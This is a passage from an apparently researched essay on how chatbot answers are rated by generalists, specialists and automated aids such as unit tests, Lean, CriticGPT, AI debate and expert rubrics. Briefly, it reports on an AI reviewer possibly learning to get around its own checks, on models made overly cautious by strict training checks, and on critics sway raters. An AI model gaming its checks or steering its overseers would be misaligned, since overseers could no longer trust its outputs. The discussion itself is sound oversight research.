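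Large gaps were more common for the pair about reactors (24.2 percent) and a pair about taking software apart to find its weaknesses (22.2 percent) than for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5 percent). We would expect this if people who didn't understand the technical terms reacted to how alarming they sounded. But almost everyone thought the Goldman Sachs questions were harmless, which left little room for large gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people without expertise in reactors or hacking produce non-attitudes when rating such content, but they did not compare experts with non-experts.

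### The 18.6 percent figure

Their most striking claim is that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the person's scores

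A result near 1 means the theme made no difference to the person's scores. The researchers then split the raters at the median, drew five at a time, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

The detailed results in the paper's appendix suggest a smaller effect. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6 percent seems to come from adding the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. The paper also reports that filtering moves the average score by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Keeping only the more consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

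Li and colleagues had also built their dataset to bring out disagreement. They aimed for 64 percent of the prompts to fall in the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a small shift in opinion can reverse a majority. An ordinary set of prompts would probably produce fewer reversals.

The inconsistency measure may also penalise careful raters. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, so one theme could contain both mild and serious requests. A rater who scores the mild ones low and the serious ones high will have more varied scores within the theme than one who gives them all 90. This could partly explain why raters with lower inconsistency tended to give higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65).

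All these results concern values, not technical correctness. There is no answer key for how harmful a prompt is, so the tests can show that people's scores are unstable but not that they are wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model, and did not test whether a "cannot judge" option would have reduced the unstable ratings.

They found that age, education, income and the other traits in the data hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company could not have screened those people out in advance. If the same is true of technical judgements, letting raters decline individual tasks would be better than excluding people by background. But general education is a poor measure of expertise, and a pharmacist's training surely helps predict who can check a drug dose.

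### What happens when the hardest prompts go unrated

Shah and Zhou note that people skip the harder questions, so skipped labels are not missing at random. A company that discards the skipped questions therefore tests its chatbot on easier prompts than its users will send.

This can lead it to choose the wrong version. Suppose that version X gives better answers than version Y on 54 percent of the ordinary prompts but only 35 percent of the specialist ones. Over all 1,000 prompts, X is better on 48.3 percent, so Y is slightly ahead. With the accuracy rates from the start of this section, and raters who recognise every specialist prompt, the company would see these results:

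| Rule | Votes for X | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rate everything | 51.5% | X |
| Skip and discard | 52.8% | X |
| Skip and route | 48.8% | Y |

Only routing leads to the right choice. When generalists rate everything, their ratings of specialist prompts are close to guesses, which hides most of Y's advantage there. Giving flagged ratings less weight reduces the noise from weak ratings, but it also makes the chatbot's specialist answers count for less, so the result gets worse, moving from 51.5 percent towards 52.8.

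A company could instead keep the flagged ratings separate and correct them for error. Raters who are right 55 percent of the time shrink any lead to a tenth of its true size. If X gets 48.5 percent of the flagged votes, 1.5 points below an even split, its true share should be about 35 percent, or 15 points below. But this works only if the company knows how accurate the raters are and if their errors are random. It also takes many ratings, because the correction multiplies chance variation by ten too.

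Gaps in coverage also affect training, because a reward model scores specialist answers even if it has seen no specialist comparisons. If raters preferred a warm and confident tone in travel advice, the reward model may favour the same tone in advice about chemotherapy. Discarding doubtful ratings keeps raters' mistakes on specialist prompts out of the data, but training can still change how the chatbot answers those prompts.

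The specialist prompts that raters fail to skip may be the ones they judge least accurately. In the earlier example, raters failed to skip 100 of the 300 specialist prompts and were right on 55 percent of those. But raters are most likely to miss the need for an expert when a wrong answer looks convincing, so their accuracy on those 100 prompts could be lower. If it is only 40 percent, overall accuracy after discarding falls from 81 to 79 percent. And if their average over all 300 is still 55 percent, they would have been right on 62.5 percent of the 200 prompts they skipped, so the company would have discarded their more accurate specialist ratings.

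Skipping can also change whose views the data contain. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. If one of these groups skipped more often, the average rating would change. The change would probably be small, since personal traits alone explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

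Shah and Zhou suggest that a company can use the pattern of skips to identify difficult questions and send them to an expert or to more non-experts. A company with no specialist available could still record the subject of each skipped question. If generalists decline half of the questions about tax and almost none about cooking, the company knows that it has few ratings on tax and can look for tax specialists first.

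## What do specialist raters add, and at what cost?

The chip maker NVIDIA has tried both discarding prompts that its raters could not judge and hiring people who could. For HelpSteer2, a public set of rated chatbot answers from 2024, it used about 1,000 raters in the United States. *HelpSteer2* explains that the researchers removed prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages because the raters had no programming expertise. In 2025 NVIDIA put code back in and recruited software engineers to rate it.

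*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes the new set, which contains 40,476 preference comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. It has four parts:

| Part | Comparisons | Extra requirement for raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | 0.896 |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, mathematics) | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
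| Languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency | 0.857 |

Three to five people separately scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or declared both answers invalid. They could search the web but could not use AI tools.

### Why the agreement figures say little

The agreement figures describe the ratings that were left after the researchers had filtered them, in four steps:

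1. Discard the comparison if anyone called both answers invalid.
2. Keep the three scores that are closest to each other.
3. Discard the comparison if those three scores are more than 2 points apart.
4. Average the three and round to a whole number. Comparisons that come out at 0 stay in the dataset, but NVIDIA did not train on them.

If five raters give −3, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the result is 2 and the −3 disappears.

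On the filtered ratings, software engineers agree with each other about as much as generalists do. This looks like evidence that expertise makes no difference, but the filter would produce high agreement from almost any raters. The measure is a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random scores:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two scores for the same comparison) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

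If five raters picked scores at random, at least three would always favour the same answer. Those three would each score it 1, 2 or 3, so their scores would be at most 2 apart and step 3 would discard nothing. Keeping the three closest scores would lower the average squared difference to about 1.04, compared with about 9.1 expected by chance. κ would then be about 0.89, the same as NVIDIA's figure for the whole dataset. With three random raters, step 3 would discard 72 percent of the comparisons, and κ for the rest would still be about 0.83.

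Reward models learned a great deal from the votes of NVIDIA's raters, so the raters were clearly not guessing. But agreement after filtering can't show whether the specialists did better than the generalists. Agreement before filtering is more informative. For the previous dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports agreement of 0.489 before the same kind of filtering and 0.843 after it.

### What the reward models learned

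A better test is whether the specialists' ratings produce a better reward model. NVIDIA tested this with two benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher reward, so guessing would score about 50%.

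Every model in this table started from the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| All four parts | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |

NVIDIA's new preference data add about 5 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. NVIDIA advertises scores of 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, which come from two different models and are about 10 points above the best reward models reported before. Part of that improvement comes from a newer starting model, which scores 77.3 and 68.6 when trained on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data.

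Science degrees and engineering experience also don't explain the 82.4, because NVIDIA chose the raters behind it for their languages. Their model did well mainly because answer length affected its choices less. When both answers were short, the multilingual model and the English one (General, STEM and Code) each chose the correct answer about 85 percent of the time. When the wrong answer was long instead, the multilingual model still chose correctly 78.3 percent of the time, but the English model did so only 59.8 percent of the time.

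The model trained only on the software engineers' ratings was even more sensitive to appearance. It scored 94.0 percent when the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and 52.2 percent when the wrong answer was. The model trained on the general raters' votes scored 90.4 and 67.5 percent. NVIDIA had told the engineers to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, so these results don't show that engineers are more easily swayed by appearance.

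Those instructions may also explain an odd result on the coding questions:

| Training data | Code in RM-Bench | Coding in JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General only | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| STEM only | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Code only | 65.5 | 54.8 |

The STEM raters had to skip anything with non-trivial code, yet their ratings produced a better judge of code than the software engineers' did. NVIDIA's researchers suggest this is because both benchmarks reward only correctness, while their raters also considered readability. The result may also be partly due to chance. The JudgeBench coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, so that section probably has only 42 pairs, and the gap between 66.7% and 54.8% is five pairs.

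The General and STEM parts allow the closest comparison between generalist and specialist raters, because the same vendor recruited both groups and the prompts came from the same collection of real conversations. The STEM part produced about the same scores with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each specialist rating may have been more useful, or the extra general comparisons may have added little. The prompts also covered different subjects, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

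Comparing the new dataset with the old one is harder still. The new one is more than four times as large, its conversations average 2,638 characters before the answer, compared with 711, and 17 newer models wrote its answers. Any of these changes could have improved the reward models even if no specialists had rated the answers.

The dataset was useful for training a chatbot. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the English reward model, and its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Training with a reward model based on the older ratings raised it to 80.7. On the coding tasks in another benchmark, WildBench, the score rose from 51.7 to 62.0 with the English reward model and to 57.6 with the older one. The multilingual reward model, which had scored highest on RM-Bench, helped least on both benchmarks. Language models grade both, so the results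 may partly reflect those models' bias toward long answers.

Other researchers got lower scores with the same ratings. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 70.4 on RM-Bench and 62.7 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for NVIDIA's own model trained on all four parts. All of the Skywork paper's datasets combined gave similar scores to HelpSteer3 alone, 70.2 and 64.0. Differences between two laboratories' set-ups can evidently affect scores by more than the 5 points that NVIDIA gained from new data.

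### Which tasks the specialists skipped

The guidelines in the appendix to *HelpSteer3-Preference* required general, STEM and multilingual raters to flag and skip a task if it involved writing or understanding non-trivial code, or if either answer contained such code. They still rated questions that call for some knowledge of computers but no programming, such as why a program won't install. All raters also had to skip tasks that required fluency in a language outside their assignment.

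The guidelines have no such flag for scientific questions outside the rater's own field. A chemist in the STEM group could get a question about fluid mechanics and would have no special instruction to pass it on. Scale AI, which supplied these raters, may have matched people to subjects before assigning tasks, but the guidelines don't describe any such matching.

The raters, whatever their expertise, also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, because NVIDIA considered these areas high-risk. The dataset therefore can't show what doctors or lawyers add.

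### Expert and crowd labels for the same texts

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have generalists and specialists rate the same answers, then train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each group's ratings. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on chatbot answers. MultiPref contains the ratings it would need, but nobody appears to have used them for this comparison. Researchers have compared the two groups this way on simpler tasks, where people label texts and a model learns to copy the labels.

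The closest is *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019), in which models learned to pick out information in abstracts of biomedical papers. The researchers had experts relabel abstracts that crowdworkers had already labelled, then trained the same model on each set of labels. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision (how much of what the model marked was right) and recall (how much of what it should have marked it found):

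F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 40 percent has an F1 of 53 percent.

Models trained on expert labels had clearly higher F1 scores than models trained on crowd labels, and the gap was larger for abstracts the researchers had classed as difficult. A model trained on all 5,000 abstracts with crowd labels did worse than one trained on a fifth of them with expert labels. The crowd-trained model had higher precision but much lower recall, so what it marked was usually right, but it missed a lot.

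*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) had a similar result. It compared how experts, two commercial crowd vendors and two GPT models labelled what customers used a product for. Models trained on either vendor's labels were significantly worse than those trained on labels from the experts or the GPT models. The experts found a use in about 30 percent of the reviews, and the vendors' workers in only 24 and 18 percent.

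In both studies, the crowd seems to have missed things more often than it reported things that weren't there. Chatbot raters could easily do the same, for example by not noticing that an answer about a drug is dangerous because it leaves out a warning. But reading a product review takes no specialist training, so the experts in the second study may have done better because they were more careful or knew the task. If experts also labelled the test texts, a model trained on expert labels would have an advantage because it copies their habits.

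### The industry's turn to specialists

Developers also have reason to look for experts because, according to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models already outperform non-experts in many cases, and only the best ratings can improve them further. For example, ratings from people who are right 60 percent of the time would do little to improve a reward model that is right 75 percent of the time, unless the developer pooled many of them.

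On Friday 12 September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off at least 500 "AI tutors" by email, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. They made up a third of its data-labelling team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes the email as saying that xAI no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The tutors' work included labelling videos and writing assignments, so not all of them were rating chatbot answers.

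The company had asked the team to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine on the Thursday night, with a deadline the next morning. More than 200 people finished them. A test can identify expertise that a CV doesn't show, but an overnight deadline also selects for people who are free that evening.

The next day xAI announced that it would "immediately surge our Specialist AI tutor team by 10x", hiring in science, finance, medicine, safety and other fields. There seems to be no public account of how many specialists it then hired. Entrepreneur counted 13 open tutor positions at the time, though one advertisement can cover many hires.

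OpenAI has recruited specialists through Handshake AI, a firm that supplies training data. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), Business Insider reported in March 2026 on a project called Stagecraft, which had employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. Their occupations ranged from soil science to commercial flying. Each freelancer invented a worker, set out what that worker had to produce, and wrote prompts that imitated the work. Handshake reviewed every submission twice and OpenAI reviewed it a third time.

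Stagecraft is good evidence that OpenAI values professional knowledge, but it is little evidence of how accurately professionals rate answers, because writing tasks and rating answers are different work. A pilot who writes a flight-planning task may know exactly what the plan should contain but never see ChatGPT's answer.

This kind of work has drawbacks besides wages. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Handshake also asked contractors for real documents, spreadsheets and code from past jobs. The contractors had to remove confidential material themselves, so confidentiality depends on each person's judgement about what a former employer would mind. Some specialists may also dislike the purpose of the work. In Business News Orange County's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026),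 one Stagecraft contractor said, "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us."

### When a specialist is worth the price

xAI offered its tutors $45 to $100 an hour, and Stagecraft paid at least $50. Handshake's website mentions up to $500 an hour for experts, according to Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. The researchers behind *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that judge answers about images, offered $250 an hour for experts in general topics, in mathematics and in each of 30 academic subjects. GlobalLogic's generalists started at $16.

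Whether such rates are worth paying depends on how badly the generalists do. In the earlier example, where specialists were right 85 percent of the time and generalists 55 percent, it took 49 generalist ratings to learn as much as from one specialist rating. The same calculation for other accuracy rates, with generalists paid $16 an hour, gives the hourly rate at which a specialist costs the same as the generalists who could replace them:

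| Generalists' accuracy | Generalist ratings per specialist rating | Break-even pay for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 49 | $784 an hour |
| 60% | 12 | $196 an hour |
| 70% | 3 | $49 an hour |
| 80% | 1.4 | $22 an hour |

Even an expert at $500 an hour is cheaper than generalists in subjects where generalists' ratings are barely better than chance. Where generalists are right 70 percent of the time, a specialist at $50 an hour about breaks even, and one at $250 is a waste of money. A company can measure its generalists' accuracy by having specialists check a few hundred of their ratings in each subject.

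The figures in the table hold only if both groups take equally long and their mistakes are random. If a specialist takes four times as long because they check what a generalist skims, their break-even rate is a quarter as high. If the generalists share a bias, adding more of them cannot make up for the lack of a specialist.

Rating projects also have to pay for review and for ratings they discard. For HelpSteer2, at least two people reviewed each rating, and NVIDIA and its vendor excluded about half of the ratings they collected. If raters are paid $250 an hour, discarding half of their ratings raises the cost to $500 for each hour of work used to train the reward model.

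### Experts who disagree

Highly paid experts still disagree. When the experts for *Multimodal RewardBench* judged whether answers were correct, all of them agreed on only 61 percent of the answers at first. After the researchers improved the instructions, the figure rose to 75 percent. The change removed more than a third of the disagreements and presumably cost much less than finding better experts.

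Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, examined where such disagreements come from. They took classification tasks from 14 published studies in political science and drew 100 texts for each. The three, all PhD students in the field, each labelled every text without discussing it, and 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models followed the same instructions. When the students disagreed about a text, the crowdworkers and models tended to disagree about it too. Clarifying a vague set of instructions raised agreement among the students, and between the students and the models.

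More qualified raters can't remove the ambiguity from a text that can reasonably mean two things. So if a company's cardiologists disagree about an answer, the company should check whether the user's question was clear before it looks for better cardiologists. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything in these results, because crowdworkers agreed with the students much less often than recent language models did on the same texts and under the same instructions.

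These tasks also differ from rating specialist answers, because whether a speech fits a category depends partly on how a researcher defines the category, while a drug dose can simply be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues note that they were not experts on all 14 topics, so they may have disagreed where a specialist would have been sure.

### Qualifications that go unused

A company that hires specialists also pays to match them to tasks. *Multimodal RewardBench* recruited separately for 30 subjects, which fits raters to questions more closely than using one pool for all of science and engineering does. But narrow specialists are harder to find and may be idle when no suitable question arrives, so the company has a reason to give them other work.

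Some specialist raters do work that doesn't use their training. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist named Osborne who checks AI-generated videos for visual flaws and inappropriate content. "I feel like I'm not using journalism skills at all," he said. Someone without journalism training could do much of this work, so an employer that pays extra for his background gets little for it.

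### Specialists who ask a chatbot

Paying for a specialist's judgement makes sense only if the specialist, rather than an AI tool, supplies it. In *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Schwartz (2026) relays a 404 Media report that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He does not say how many were specialists or what tasks they had. NVIDIA forbade its raters to use AI tools, and both of its vendors took steps to prevent it, but a rater working at home could still open a chatbot on a second device.

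A chatbot isn't necessarily a worse reference than the web, and its answer may be better than the rater's own. But when a rater consults one, the company pays $50 or more an hour for an opinion it could get from the chatbot for a few cents, and records it as an independent human check. If the same model wrote one of the answers being rated, its output may also be biased towards that answer.

Checks on agreement can make this worse. Suppose five software engineers compare two programs, and three of them paste the programs into the same chatbot, which rates the first one higher. All three enter −2. The other two read the code, find a serious bug in the first program, and enter 2 and 3. NVIDIA's filter would keep the three identical scores and record −2 with perfect agreement. A firm that dismisses raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would dismiss the two who read the code. The firm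 could catch the other three by including comparisons that its own experts have already checked and that popular chatbots get wrong.

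## Can tests, AI critics and rubrics replace expertise?

A rater who secretly pastes an answer into a chatbot gives the company an AI's opinion under a person's name. Companies can also use software openly, to help raters or to replace them. Each rating then takes less expertise, but someone still has to write the tests or criteria and notice the software's mistakes.

### Tests that run the code

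A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. In the earlier example, a user wanted to remove duplicates from a list of email addresses without changing the order. A programmer could write a test that supplies the addresses of Zoe, Adam and Zoe again, and checks that the code returns Zoe followed by Adam. Answer B, which used `dict.fromkeys`, always passes. Answer A, which used `set`, fails whenever it puts Adam first. A's clear explanation doesn't affect the result, because the test runs only the code.

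During training, a developer can run such tests on every program the model writes and reward the ones that pass. This avoids the main problem with reward models, since the reward doesn't depend on what a rater would think of the program.

The test above is too weak, though. With only two different addresses, answer A gets the order right by luck about half the time. A test with ten addresses would almost always catch the bug, but only someone who knows that Python's sets don't keep their order would think to write it. The programmer's expertise now goes into the test instead of each rating. One test can check thousands of answers, but a mistake in it affects all of them.

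The reward in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues had the same weakness, because it relied on two easy tests. Other tests are too strict. A test might fail a working program because it requires an error message with exact wording that the task didn't specify.

This happened often in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, where flawed tests are most likely, so the rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower. But those 82 problems alone make up about 16 percent of the benchmark.

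A faulty test rejects the same correct program every time, so running it again doesn't help. How much this matters depends on what the test is used for. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI tolerates oversensitive checks when training models to write code, because it wants to catch as many mistakes as possible. They also warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such checks may become overly cautious.

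### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning as well as the result. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in full detail, and its core program checks every step against the rules of logic.

One of the earlier answers to x² = 3x divided both sides by x and lost the solution x = 0. An attempt to prove in Lean that 3 is the only solution would fail at that step, because Lean's rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero. A rater who has forgotten algebra only has to check whether Lean accepts the proof. A developer can also reward a model only for accepted proofs, so that a confident tone doesn't increase the reward.

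But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the user's question. It would accept a proof that 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, which is true. The dice answer's mistake was treating 2/3 as the chance of rolling at least one six. To catch that mistake, someone would have to state the question itself in Lean, with four independent rolls, which takes knowledge of both probability and Lean.

Code and mathematics are unusual in having automatic checks. A paragraph of advice about a heart drug can't be run like code to see whether it is right. Even in code, a unit test doesn't measure whether the comments will help the next programmer.

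### An AI that looks for bugs

Where there is no test, a developer can train a model to find mistakes and explain them to the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to quote parts of an answer and comment on what is wrong with them.

In one example from the CriticGPT paper, a user wants a program that opens files only from the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT's critique is that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A rater who would not have spotted this bug can confirm it by seeing that "/safedir-old" also starts with "/safedir".

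To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors tried to write bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they had planted the bug, they could easily see which critiques had found it, while someone judging a critique of unfamiliar code might not know whether it had missed anything.

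The researchers then compared the critic with contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent around 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they sometimes lacked domain knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.

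The critics also raised many more false alarms than people did, flagging trivial points or bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but had fewer false alarms. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other contractors preferred these assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60 percent of the time.

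A critic that makes more comments tends to find more real bugs and more imaginary ones. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages quoted

Raising the bonus makes the critiques longer. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would lead to the best ratings, because testing each one would have required collecting a separate set of ratings and training a separate model.

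The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second raters saw "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6 percent of them as poorly.

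These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. If it criticised half of the answers rated flawless, the problems found would affect 12 percent of all answers with that rating. Some reviewers may also have accepted false complaints. OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about problems the critic had made up.

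The contractors were programmers, so the study doesn't show how much CriticGPT would help someone who can't program. A non-programmer can follow the point about "/safedir-old" but may be unable to refute an equally fluent complaint about a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues also did not train a chatbot on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

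### Code review at a larger scale

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. By late 2025 OpenAI had a successor that could read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz and colleagues report that this successor was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments.

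The developers deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They describe the value of a comment as

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves $100, checking an AI critic's comment costs $10 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm costs another $20. A comment is worth making if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being correct. A rater who can't program might have to pay an engineer $60 to check it, which raises the threshold to 67 percent. The critic is therefore less useful to a non-expert, unless it raises far fewer false alarms.

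These figures are OpenAI's own, and a programmer who changes the code after a comment has not necessarily confirmed the bug. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. When OpenAI's coding system writes the code, the reviewer is the same underlying model, so it may miss the errors that the writer missed. The reviewer's comments led to changes somewhat less often on code written entirely by that system (46 percent) than on code written by people (53 percent). The researchers still judge it similarly effective on both, but admit they have no direct way to measure whether the model has learned to get around its own checks.

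### Two AIs that argue

With a single critic, the rater has to decide whether to believe it. In a debate, a second AI tries to show what is wrong with the first one's argument. For the dice question, the AI defending 52 percent could point out that its opponent's method gives 117 percent for seven rolls. A rater who wouldn't have thought of that test can still see that a probability above 100 percent is impossible.

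*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Each question had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two debaters who could read the story each argued for one answer before a judge who could not read it. The debate lasted three rounds, and each debater had up to 150 words a round. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

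For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. These are the percentages of questions that judges got right:

| What the judge had | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Model judges with one adviser did worse as the adviser became more persuasive, which is similar to what Wen and colleagues reported. In debates, the judges did better when both sides became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more.

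The judges did not have the story, but they could easily have understood it. Any reader would understand a quoted line in which the captain leaves the ship. But if two debaters each quoted a genuine sentence from a cardiology guideline, a lay judge might not know which one applied to the patient. The verified quotations also gave judges facts they could trust, which a rater can't count on when the dispute is about how to interpret the evidence.

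Khan and colleagues also chose questions on which everyone who read the story without a time limit picked the same answer. They recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 with the highest agreement and the best explanations. In ordinary rating work, both answers can be wrong.

### Raters who take the AI's word

When raters get help from an AI, a company can end up with the AI's opinion rather than theirs, even if every rater reads the answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this with 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

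Without help, a majority of the workers chose 40 percent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the researchers presented them. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the effect.

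The researchers then scored GPT-4's labels, treating the workers' labels as correct. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its labels were the same both times. A company that lets a model advise its raters and then tests the model against their ratings could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the model.

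The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. Unassisted workers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 excerpts, while workers who saw the suggestions found it in 19. Workers were no faster with help but felt more confident, so no one would have noticed a problem from their speed or confidence.

This task had no definite right answers, and some suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had missed. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who might reject more of the suggestions. OpenAI's contractors, who could program, often deleted CriticGPT's comments, which suggests that people with relevant skills don't accept everything they see. But a generalist rating an answer on cardiology has less basis for judging it than someone reading about a family's views on vaccines, and so less reason to overrule the AI.

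A company could ask raters for a verdict before and after showing them the AI's critique, to see how often they change it to agree with the AI. It could also mix in false critiques written by its experts and see how many raters accept them.

### Criteria written by experts

An expert can also help by listing in advance what a good answer must contain. Such a list is known as a rubric. For a question about lisinopril, a pharmacist might write three criteria:

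| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 10 mg once a day as the usual starting dose for adults | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says to get emergency help if the face or tongue swells | 3 | Met | Met |
| Warns against taking it during pregnancy | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 10 |

A generalist can mark these criteria correctly without knowing any pharmacology, because marking them only requires reading comprehension. A language model can mark them too. If the pharmacist earns $100 an hour and takes half an hour to write the rubric, it costs $50. That is expensive for rating one answer, but only 5 cents per answer if the rubric is used to rate a thousand answers to the same question.

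Now suppose that answer B also recommends potassium tablets. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood, so this advice could be dangerous, but B still gets full marks. The pharmacist could add a criterion that takes off ten points for recommending potassium, but can't foresee every bad suggestion. A general criterion such as "the advice is safe" would cover the potassium, but a pharmacist would have to judge whether an answer meets it. Specific criteria need less expertise to mark but are more likely to miss something unexpected.

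For OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, clinicians wrote separate criteria for each case, such as which medicines an answer must mention and at what dose (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*). A language model, GPT-4.1, then marks each criterion as met or unmet. The HealthBench team reported that GPT-4.1 matched expert judges on all 34 criteria they used for the comparison.

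That agreement shows that a model can apply the physicians' criteria about as well as physicians can, but it doesn't show that the criteria include everything that matters. Other research also favours specific criteria. In work by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), rubrics written for each question gave better results than coarser ones when a language model did the marking.

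### Language models as judges

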